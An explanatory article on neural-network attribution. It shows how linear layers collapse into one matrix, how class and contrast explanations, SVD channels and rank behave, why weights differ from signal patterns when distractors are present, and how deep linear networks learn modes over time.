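# Collapsing a Neural Network's Layers into One Matrix to Explain Its Outputs

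## How a stack of layers becomes one matrix

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. A network that classifies pictures ends with a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training on examples sets the weights inside the layers. There are usually far too many weights for anyone to tell from them why a picture scored high for "heron", so researchers have developed methods that divide a score among the inputs, giving the amount each pixel added or subtracted. This is called attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) define in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* as breaking a single prediction down into one contribution per input feature.

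The easiest network to explain this way is one whose layers are all linear. Each layer is then a matrix, and multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix that produces the same output as the network for every input. Linear algebra has good tools for decomposing a matrix, and the parts limit how the network can be explained. Networks in practical use are not linear, but there are several ways to get a matrix from them. How useful each one is depends on which outputs the matrix reproduces exactly, how large its errors are on the rest, and whether changing the network has the effect that the matrix predicts.

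### Layers, features and class directions

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The matrix has one row for each unit of the layer, and a unit's output, its activation, is the dot product of its row with the input. Feed an input $x$ through $m$ such layers and the result is

$$h = W_m W_{m-1}\cdots W_1\,x = A x, \qquad A = W_m W_{m-1}\cdots W_1,$$

with the first layer on the right because it acts first. $A$ is the effective matrix. Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, begin from the same collapse before they turn to nonlinear networks.

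The vector $h$ holds the penultimate features, which are the input to the last linear layer, the classifier. The classifier has one weight vector $w_c$, called the class direction, for each class $c$. The score of class $c$ is the dot product $y_c = w_c^\top h$.

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden units and two features:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad A=W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

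Each entry of $A$ is the sum of the weights of all the routes from one input to one feature. The second input reaches the first feature by two routes, one through each hidden unit, with weights $1\cdot 1$ and $1\cdot(-1)$. These cancel, so that entry of $A$ is zero.

Signs need care in a stack because positive and negative routes can cancel. Any matrix can be split into its positive and negative entries, but the positive part of a product is generally not the product of the positive parts. $A$ has no negative entries, so its positive part is $A$ itself. The product of the positive parts of $W_1$ and $W_2$ instead has rows $(2,1,2)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, because it includes the routes that cancelled in $A$. Some versions of relevance propagation, a family of explanation methods, multiply positive matrices in this way, and their explanations lose information about which class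 is being explained.

$A$ determines the network's function but not the weights of its individual layers. For example, a first layer with rows $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$, followed by a second layer that doubles the first unit, gives the same $A$ without any cancellation. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, study the set of all weights that multiply out to a given matrix, which is infinite for any network with more than one layer. They focus on such simple networks because, in their view, nobody can fully understand how nonlinear networks train without understanding linear ones.

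### Carrying the class direction back to the input

Brackets can go anywhere in a matrix product. Instead of pushing the input forward to the features, one can pull the class direction back to the inputs:

$$y_c = w_c^\top (A x) = (A^\top w_c)^\top x = e_c^\top x, \qquad e_c = A^\top w_c .$$

The vector $e_c$, called the class explanation, has one weight per input coordinate. Each product $(e_c)_i\,x_i$ is the contribution of one input coordinate to the score of class $c$, and the contributions add up exactly to that score.

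Give the example two classes, with directions $w_a=(1,1)$ and $w_b=(1,-1)$. Their explanations are

$$e_a=(2,1,2),\qquad e_b=(2,-1,2).$$

For the input $x=(3,1,2)$, the contributions are $(6,1,4)$ to class $a$ and $(6,-1,4)$ to class $b$. They sum to scores of 11 and 9, so the network predicts class $a$.

Layers usually add a constant vector, the bias, after multiplying. Two layers then compute $W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = Ax + (W_2b_1+b_2)$, and the score becomes $e_c^\top x+\beta_c$, where the constant $\beta_c$ isn't part of any input's contribution. One remedy is to compare $x$ with a baseline input $x'$. The products $(e_c)_i(x_i-x'_i)$ sum to $y_c(x)-y_c(x')$ because the constant cancels. Sarpong and Commey state the requirement in this form and call it completeness. But the contributions now depend on the choice of baseline. Even without an explicit baseline, the zero point of the input scale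 acts as one. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, points out that shifting the input values and adjusting the first layer's bias to compensate changes the contributions but leaves the function of the raw pixels the same.

How much the biases matter varies between networks. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that three standard image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a ResNet-50, lose only a little accuracy when trained without biases. By contrast, in *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to reproduce pictures of rotated squares. When the network had biases, the biases generated most of each square, and the part that depended on the input through a matrix only corrected the edges. Explaining that network by $e_c$ alone would miss most of its output.

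### Why one class and not another

The class explanation has long been shown as a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced class saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a class. The motivation was a linear score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. By that rule, inputs 1 and 3 matter most to class $a$ in the example, since each has weight 2 and input 2 has weight 1.

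That is right about the size of the score and wrong about the decision. Inputs 1 and 3 add the same amount to both classes. The contrast explanation,

$$e_a-e_b = A^\top(w_a-w_b) = (0,2,0),$$

has only input 2 in it. Change input 2 from 1 to −1 and the scores swap to 9 and 11. Change inputs 1 and 3 to anything at all and $a$ stays ahead by 2.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied this idea to the penultimate features of a language classifier. Only the direction $w_c-w_k$ decides between classes $c$ and $k$; a feature direction at right angles to it supports both classes equally. Their classifier judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral to it, and they removed the information about word overlap between the two sentences from its features. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.433 on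 the choice between entailment and neutral, and 0.006 on the choice between entailment and contradiction. Word overlap was therefore a reason to choose entailment over neutral but almost no reason to choose it over contradiction, a difference that a single list of reasons for entailment could not have shown.

A stronger argument for contrasts comes from probabilities. Most classifiers convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Adding one vector $q$ to every class direction does exactly this to the scores, but it also shifts every explanation by $A^\top q$. With $q=(-1,0)$, the two explanations in the example become $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$. Inputs 1 and 3 drop out of both explanations, even though the network's probabilities are the same as before.

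Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a version of this for heat maps computed at the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. Adding any map whatever to the heat maps of all classes leaves the predictions alone. The differences between maps do not move, and they are enough to compute the probabilities. For a linear network without biases their formula reads

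$$p_c = \Big(\sum_{k}\exp\big(-(e_c-e_k)^\top x\big)\Big)^{-1},$$

which gives class $a$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ in the example. Setpal and Liu had a practical use in mind. They wanted to train classifiers to ignore the background of a picture, and if the training penalty falls on background credit in single-class maps, a network can satisfy it by shifting all the maps together while relying on the background as much as ever.

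### Channels

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or channels:

$$A=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction among the inputs, each $u_i$ is a direction among the features, and the singular value $s_i$ is a positive number that gives the channel's strength. All these directions have length one, the $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_i$. Channel $i$ takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $s_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The channels are usually ordered from strongest to weakest. Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of an input direction has no meaning by itself.

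Put the sum into the class explanation. Since $A^\top=\sum_i s_i v_i u_i^\top$,

$$e_c = A^\top w_c = \sum_i s_i\,(u_i\cdot w_c)\,v_i .$$

A channel's weight in the explanation of a class is therefore its strength times its overlap with the class direction. Contrasts between classes $c$ and $k$ use the same formula, with $w_c-w_k$ in place of $w_c$.

In the example the strong channel has $s_1=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, input direction $v_1=(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ and feature direction $u_1=(1,0)$. The weak channel has $s_2=1$, $v_2=(0,1,0)$ and $u_2=(0,1)$. Both classes overlap with the strong channel by exactly 1, so it gives $(2,0,2)$ to each. With the weak channel the overlaps are $+1$ and $-1$:

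$$e_a=(2,0,2)+(0,1,0),\qquad e_b=(2,0,2)-(0,1,0).$$

Deleting the weak channel changes both explanations to $(2,0,2)$, so the two classes tie on every input. For $x=(3,1,2)$, both scores become 10. The strong channel contributed most of both original scores, but the difference between them came entirely from the weak channel. The standard argument for the deletion is that no other single-channel matrix is closer to $A$, and that the remaining matrix keeps 8/9 of the sum of the squared entries. That argument concerns how well the whole matrix is approximated, not whether the difference between the classes is preserved.

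Druc and colleagues use the same decomposition on nonlinear networks, one input at a time, and warn that a stronger channel does not necessarily contribute more. In their network for rotated squares (the version without biases), the strongest channel had a coefficient of 5 for one picture and the next had 25, because the picture was much more closely aligned with the weaker channel's input direction. Negative contributions can also cancel positive ones, so Druc and colleagues sort the positive and negative terms into two lists and add them pairwise until only one sign is left. This preserves the total, but it pairs terms by their position in the lists, so a channel can disappear from the explanation because it was paired with an unrelated one.

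### What rank allows

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and so the number of its channels. A stack cannot have more channels than its narrowest layer has units, counting the input and the penultimate features as layers. If some layer has only $r$ units, everything after it is a function of $r$ numbers, so the features can vary in at most $r$ independent directions, however wide the later layers are. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya note that hidden layers of given widths can produce every matrix whose rank is at most the smallest of those widths.

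The number of classes also limits the contrast explanations. With $C$ classes, every difference $w_c-w_k$ is a linear combination of the $C-1$ differences between the last class and each of the others. Multiplying by $A^\top$ cannot add dimensions, and the results lie in a space of dimension $\operatorname{rank}A$. The contrast explanations therefore span at most $\min(\operatorname{rank}A,\;C-1)$ dimensions. With two classes, they span at most one dimension, whatever the size of the network.

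*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports numbers that show how far apart the two limits can be. They come from nonlinear networks, so the matrix is the Jacobian, which contains the first derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs; for a linear network it is just $A$. A classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units and 10 classes had 512 non-zero singular values, which is the width limit. The contrasts among ten digits can use at most nine dimensions. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, typically had only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero, out of a possible 3,072 on the input side. That is suggestively close to nine, but counting large singular values does not show whether the surviving channels separate the classes, and in the three-input example the largest channel does not.

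Counting the singular values that are clearly above zero is one way to estimate an effective rank. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) compares several others. The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. A variant divides the sum of the singular values by the largest one, without squaring. Roy and Vetterli's version treats the singular values as shares of a total, computes the entropy of the shares and exponentiates it. For the example, whose true rank is 2, these measures give 1.13, 1.35 and 1.78 respectively. All such measures equal the true rank when the non-zero singular values are equal, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes. Otherwise they differ in how much weight they give the small ones, so an effective rank is nearly useless unless the measure is named.

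### The choice of feature coordinates

There is a more basic problem with reading anything off the singular values of $A$. Pick any invertible matrix $M$, replace $A$ by $MA$, and replace each class direction $w_c$ by $M^{-\top}w_c$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. The new explanation is

$$(MA)^\top M^{-\top}w_c = A^\top M^\top M^{-\top} w_c = A^\top w_c = e_c ,$$

the same as the old one. The scores are the same too, for every input. All that has changed is the system of coordinates for the features, and the classifier has changed to match. But the singular values of $MA$ are in general different from those of $A$, unless $M$ only rotates or reflects.

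In the example, let $M$ multiply the second feature by 4.

| | Original features | Second feature × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Class directions | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, ¼) and (1, −¼) |
| Singular values | 2.83 and 1 | 4 and 2.83 |
| Explanations | (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 2) |
| Explanations without the weaker channel | (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) |

The two networks compute the same function. Dropping the weaker channel ruins the classifier in the original coordinates but leaves every probability unchanged in the new ones, because the weaker channel is now the one that both classes share. The stable rank also changes, from 1.13 to 1.5, as do the signed parts of $A$ if $M$ flips the sign of a feature. The rank, $e_c$ and the contrasts do not change.

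Changes of this kind are also the only ones possible. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two networks that have the same number of features and give identical scores on every input. They prove that if the networks' features and class directions both fill the feature space, exactly one invertible matrix turns the features of one network into those of the other, with the classifier adjusted to compensate. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives the corresponding result for networks that give equal probabilities, in which case the class directions have to match only up to a shared shift.

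Decomposing a matrix whose rows are the class explanations gives singular values that do not depend on $M$. In the example they are 4 and $\sqrt2$ for any choice of feature coordinates. A shared shift of the class directions still changes them, but subtracting the average explanation from each row first removes this effect. The rows then become $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$, which contain only the contrast between the classes, and the one non-zero singular value is $\sqrt2$. However, this decomposition describes the network together with its classifier, so it omits features that no class uses.

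Armenta makes the general case for such matrices. His "knowledge matrix" has one row per class, containing the contributions of the inputs and one extra entry for the biases. It stays the same when the hidden units are changed in ways that preserve the network's function, while the hidden activations do not. But in his test of detecting adversarial inputs, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, penultimate features from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 did better than the knowledge matrix with five of six detectors and against all sixteen attacks. Features can therefore be useful in the coordinates that training gives them, even though other coordinates could give the same function.

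### When the layers are not linear

All of this requires $A$ to be one fixed matrix, and a single nonlinear unit can break this requirement. The most common such unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix that turns 1 into 1 must turn −1 into −1, but a ReLU turns −1 into 0, so no matrix can match it for every input. However, each particular input determines which units pass their numbers on. Wang and colleagues hold that pattern fixed and obtain a matrix, or frozen map, that gives exactly the network's output for that input. The frozen map has an SVD and class explanations like any other matrix, but the next input may need a different map.

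*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to much larger networks. It computes frozen maps for language models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters and finds that a few channels are enough to approximate each map. But the strengths of those channels depend on the coordinates of the model's output features, so the remaining channels may still affect which word the model predicts.

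## A linear model with a distractor: weights are not the signal

In a linear network, the class explanation $e_c$ gives the exact effect of every input on a class score. However, it may not show where in the input the evidence for the class lies. Interpreting it that way can be badly wrong even for a model with two inputs, one output and perfect weights.

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues work through such a model in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Its inputs mix a signal $s$, which the model should output, with a distractor $d$, which varies independently of $s$:

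$$x = s\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+d\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}s+d\\ d\end{pmatrix}.$$

Input 1 contains the signal $s$ plus the distractor, and input 2 contains the distractor alone. Subtracting input 2 from input 1 leaves $s$, so $w=(1,-1)$ are the only weights that always recover it. Input 2 on its own contains no information about $s$, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as input 1's.

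The contributions are no more reliable than the weights. Suppose $s=1$. If $d=10$, the inputs are 11 and 10, and their contributions are 11 and −10. If $d=-10$, the inputs are −9 and −10, and their contributions are −9 and 10. The contributions add up to the correct output of 1 in both cases, but input 2 seems to count heavily against the signal in the first and for it in the second.

### Filters and patterns

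The filter is the set of weights that extracts the signal, here $(1,-1)$. The pattern is the direction in which the signal appears in the data, here $(1,0)$, because the input moves by $(1,0)$ when $s$ rises by 1 and $d$ stays fixed.

A filter has to pass the signal at the right size, so its dot product with the pattern must be 1. It also has to block the distractor, so its dot product with the distractor's direction must be 0. The same filter can meet both conditions for many different patterns. In each row below, input 1 minus input 2 equals $s$, so a model that has learned the task has the weights $(1,-1)$.

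| Inputs | Pattern | Input 2 as $s$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| $(s+d,\;d)$ | $(1,0)$ | no change |
| $(2s+d,\;s+d)$ | $(2,1)$ | rises |
| $(d,\;d-s)$ | $(0,-1)$ | falls |

The negative weight on input 2 therefore does not show whether input 2 contains the signal, or with which sign. In the last row, input 1 is the one that contains only the distractor.

### Computing the pattern

What the weights leave out is how the inputs vary together. Assume the inputs have mean zero, and call the model's output $\hat y=w^\top x$. Now write the input as $x=a\hat y+r$, a fixed direction times the output plus a remainder $r$ that is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat y$ removes $r$ and leaves $\operatorname{cov}(x,\hat y)=a\operatorname{var}(\hat y)$. Since $\hat y$ is itself $w^\top x$, this becomes

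$$a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x)\,w}{w^\top\operatorname{cov}(x)\,w}.$$

If $s$ and $d$ both have variance 1, the example gives

$$\operatorname{cov}(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{cov}(x)\,w=\begin{pmatrix}2-1\\1-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad w^\top\operatorname{cov}(x)\,w=1,$$

and so $a=(1,0)$, the true pattern. A stronger distractor would not change the result, because the filter removes it completely.

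This depends on the weights cancelling the distractor. If the distractor has variance 100 and training stops at the weights $(1,-0.9)$, the output is $s+0.1d$ and the formula gives $(5.5,5)$, which is close to the distractor's direction. That result describes the model fairly, since half the variance of its output comes from the distractor, but it describes the signal poorly.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, and the pattern is a rescaled copy of the filter. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so images are far from meeting this condition.

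### Where the distinction comes from

The formula comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues wrote *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) for researchers who train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then read the large weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Their opening example has the same arithmetic as the one above, with a heartbeat as a possible distractor. In another example, a classifier uses two recording channels to distinguish two experimental conditions. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The pattern, however, is proportional to $(1,0)$. Both weights are positive this time, so a distractor does not always have a negative weight.

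Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the data, from forward models, which describe how the signal produces the data. They prove that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model whose noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signals. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the filters, the patterns are the columns of $\operatorname{cov}(x)\,W\operatorname{cov}(W^\top x)^{-1}$. For a single filter, this reduces to the formula above.

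The weights are enough in one case, when there are as many independent filters as inputs. The covariances then cancel, and the patterns are the columns of $W^{-\top}$. For example, if the two-input model has a second output that recovers $d$ from input 2 with the filter $(0,1)$, the patterns are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the true directions of the signal and the distractor. An image classifier with thousands of pixels and ten classes has far too few outputs for this.

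Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in a square grid to see how large the effect could be. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise the rest. The filters of three logistic regression classifiers had correlations of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with the true pattern of the signal, with the lowest from the classifier that had no penalty on large weights. The patterns computed from these filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. Penalties helped, but a penalty that sets many weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a filter with few non-zero weights can still require a non-zero weight on the distractor's channel.

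Researchers in the field now use the formula routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it through a standard software package and keeps only the size of each entry, because arbitrary choices such as the class labels can influence the sign.

### What a negative entry in a class explanation means

Since $y_c=e_c^\top x$, the class explanation $e_c=A^\top w_c$ is a filter. A pixel can have a negative entry because it is usually bright when the class is absent, or because it measures the lighting and the network subtracts the lighting from other pixels. A pixel with a negative entry can even be brighter when the class is present, like input 2 in the middle row of the table. $A$ and the class directions are the same in all these cases, so factorising them cannot distinguish the cases. The contrast explanation $e_c-e_k$ is also ambiguous in this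 way, because it is the filter for the difference between two scores.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

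The filter is still a correct explanation of the model. Raising input 2 by 1 while input 1 stays fixed lowers the output by 1, which matches its weight. The pattern would be the wrong explanation here, and it can also make the opposite error. In the three-input network of the previous section, only input 2 affects the choice between the two classes, and the contrast explanation is $(0,2,0)$. If the inputs all have variance 1, inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and input 3 is uncorrelated with both, the pattern for the contrast is $(0.4,0.5,0)$. It gives input 1 almost as much weight as input 2, although changing input 1 alone cannot affect the decision.

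Which vector to use depends on the question. In Haufe and colleagues' examples, a surgeon who must know which tissue takes part in a function before cutting needs the pattern, while the designer of a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs the filter. *Null importance* (2026) generalises the point. An input can be relevant because it is associated with the outcome, improves prediction, changes the fitted function or has a causal effect, and comparing explanation methods makes sense only if they target the same kind of relevance.

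Intervention tests don't show where the signal is because, like the filter, they measure how the model uses its inputs. A common test shuffles one input among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. In the two-input example with unit variances, shuffling input 1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling input 2 raises it to 2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general result for two correlated inputs. Shuffling, deletion and the gradient all assign importance to the suppressor, while the pattern gives it zero. The tests correctly show that the model uses input 2, and would mislead only someone trying to locate the signal.

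### Patterns for the units of a layer

*Learning how to explain neural networks* introduced PatternNet, an explanation method based on these patterns. PatternNet estimates a pattern for each unit from the data that reaches its layer, then replaces the unit's weights with that pattern when propagating a score back through the network. For a single linear layer of class scores, the saliency map of class $c$ becomes the pattern of $e_c$ instead of $e_c$ itself.

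Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that multiplying by the covariance matrix is also one step of power iteration, which finds the direction of greatest variance by repeating that multiplication. One step does no harm to a perfect filter, but if the filter is imperfect, the step amplifies any strong distractor that gets through. When PatternNet chains such steps through many layers, the maps of different classes become alike.

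A nonlinear model has no single filter to convert. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, then compute a pattern for it from training examples, giving more weight to the nearer ones. They use the fitted model's output in the covariance and not the true label, because the label would explain the task instead of the network. Their method, PatternLocal, has to handle cases like this one:

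$$x=(s_1+d,\;s_2-d,\;d),\qquad y=\operatorname{sign}(s_1s_2).$$

The third input again contains only the distractor. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, whose derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, so the gradient assigns a nonzero weight to the distractor almost everywhere. The pattern's third entry is zero when it is computed with the covariances of the full data. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to preserve those covariances. In a very small round neighbourhood, the examples vary about equally in every direction, so the pattern turns back into the filter.

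Wilming and other critics of weight maps have proposed that an input must be statistically associated with the target to count as important. The same example exposes a weakness in this rule. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with $y$ on its own, because the sign of a product can't be predicted from one factor alone. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues on similar grounds that measuring importance one input at a time is insufficient.

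### Tests with known distractors

Researchers have built image sets where they know which pixels matter. In one of them, XAI-TRIS, each picture shows a T or an L made of four blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a model can use the pixels around a shape to remove noise from the shape itself. In these tests, a correct map highlights only the shape.

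Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with established explanation methods on these images, tuning the settings of each method. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the others when the class depended on a combination of both shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate over a smoothed background, it still beat the other explanation methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors don't use the network, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a map explains the network. PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up with each other, so it suits brain scans better than holiday photographs.

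Another possible remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of whitening with 16 explanation methods. Three versions brought average performance on smoothed backgrounds nearly back to the level for unsmoothed ones, but the gains varied widely between explanation methods, and they conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. The two-input example shows why. Standard whitening replaces the inputs with $(2s+d,\;2d-s)/\sqrt5$, and the correct weights become $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$. The filter and pattern now agree, but only because whitening has mixed some of the signal into the second coordinate.

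With ordinary photographs, distractors may not be the main problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures, some of which had a translucent watermark. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever set the network had trained on. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, compared with 2% or 3% for whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training.

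The measure uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a watermark that counts towards "dog" from one that counts against it, and it may miss some of what the networks learned. But Clark and Oliveira's team also reversed the brightness scale, giving dark pixels the high numbers, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. Two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Both methods depend on the raw pixel values, as the products $(e_c)_i\,x_i$ do in a linear model.

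## Deep linear networks: what training puts into the matrix

A stack of linear layers can represent only what a single matrix can, but depth still affects which matrix training produces and the order in which its parts appear. The mathematics of linear networks is simple enough to trace the explanations back to the statistics of the training data.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive what training puts into the matrix for a network with one hidden layer, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the outputs are its properties, such as the ability to fly. The product $W_2W_1$ includes the final layer, so each row is the explanation $e_c$ of one output, and the singular values do not depend on the choice of feature coordinates.

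### One equation per mode

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error, which here is the squared difference between predicted and true outputs. If the steps are small enough, the network sees many examples before its weights change noticeably, and only averages over the data matter. Write $\Sigma_x$ for the average of $xx^\top$ and $\Sigma_{yx}$ for the average of $yx^\top$, which records how each output varies with each input. The weights then follow

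$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma_{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma_x\right)W_1^\top,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. The bracket vanishes when $W_2W_1=\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_x^{-1}$, which is the solution of ordinary linear regression. With a wide enough hidden layer and enough time, the deep network and the single matrix end up in the same place.

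To follow the route, Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, so that $\Sigma_x$ is the identity. They then decompose the input-output correlations:

$$\Sigma_{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

Each term, or mode, links a direction among the inputs to a direction among the outputs. If the starting weights are small and do not mix the modes, each mode develops independently of the others. Let $c$ and $d$ be the strengths with which the first and second layers transmit one mode. The matrix equations reduce to

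$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=d\,(s-cd),\qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,(s-cd).$$

Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the strength of the other. Small starting weights are roughly equal in both layers, so set $c=d$. The mode's strength in the product, $a=cd$, then obeys

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a),\qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength. The curve is S-shaped. For a long time almost nothing happens, because both layers are weak and each holds the other back. Then the mode rises quickly and levels off at $s$. It reaches half its final strength at

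$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

The second half of the curve mirrors the first, so a mode that starts at a tiny strength $\epsilon$ comes within $\epsilon$ of its final value in about twice the time it takes to get halfway, or $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, and strong modes finish first. Without a hidden layer, the equation is $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, and every mode covers half the distance to its final value in $0.69\tau$, whatever its strength.

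Simulations that start from small random weights follow the formula closely. The formula doesn't describe a network whose weights already encode a lot of knowledge when training begins.

Training from small weights also fixes the singular values of the effective matrix $A$, which is $W_1$ in this network. The two layers share each mode equally, so these singular values are close to $\sqrt{a_\alpha}$. The function alone does not determine them. After such training, only a rotation of the feature coordinates remains arbitrary.

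### What an explanation shows halfway through

In their smallest simulation, Saxe and colleagues use four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants a third, and each item has one property to itself. Flying belongs only to the canary, swimming only to the salmon and bark only to the oak. Suppose $\Sigma_{yx}$ has a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere, and every mode starts at a strength of one millionth. The formulas give these times:

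| Mode | Singular value | Time to half strength, one hidden layer | Time to half strength, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four items together | 2.65 | 2.8τ | 0.7τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.1τ | 0.7τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 0.7τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 0.7τ |

At time $5\tau$ the animal–plant mode has 95% of its final strength and the canary–salmon mode has 2%. With the weights in the order canary, salmon, oak, rose, the explanations of two outputs are then

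$$e_{\text{fly}}\approx(0.50,\,0.48,\,0.01,\,0.01),\qquad e_{\text{swim}}\approx(0.48,\,0.50,\,0.01,\,0.01).$$

The contrast between flying and bark is $(0.49,0.46,-0.49,-0.46)$, which clearly separates animals from plants. The contrast between flying and swimming is $(0.02,-0.02,0,0)$, which is almost zero. An explanation taken at this moment can show why the network treats an item as an animal, but the matrix contains hardly any information about which animal it is. By the end of training, the explanations for flying and swimming are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$.

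The halfway explanation is accurate. The network does give a salmon a score of 0.48 for flying, because it has learned that some animals fly but not yet which ones. The score later falls to zero as the network learns the canary–salmon mode, which contributes negatively to the salmon's score. Saxe and colleagues compare this rise and fall to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, and prove that it never occurs in a network without a hidden layer.

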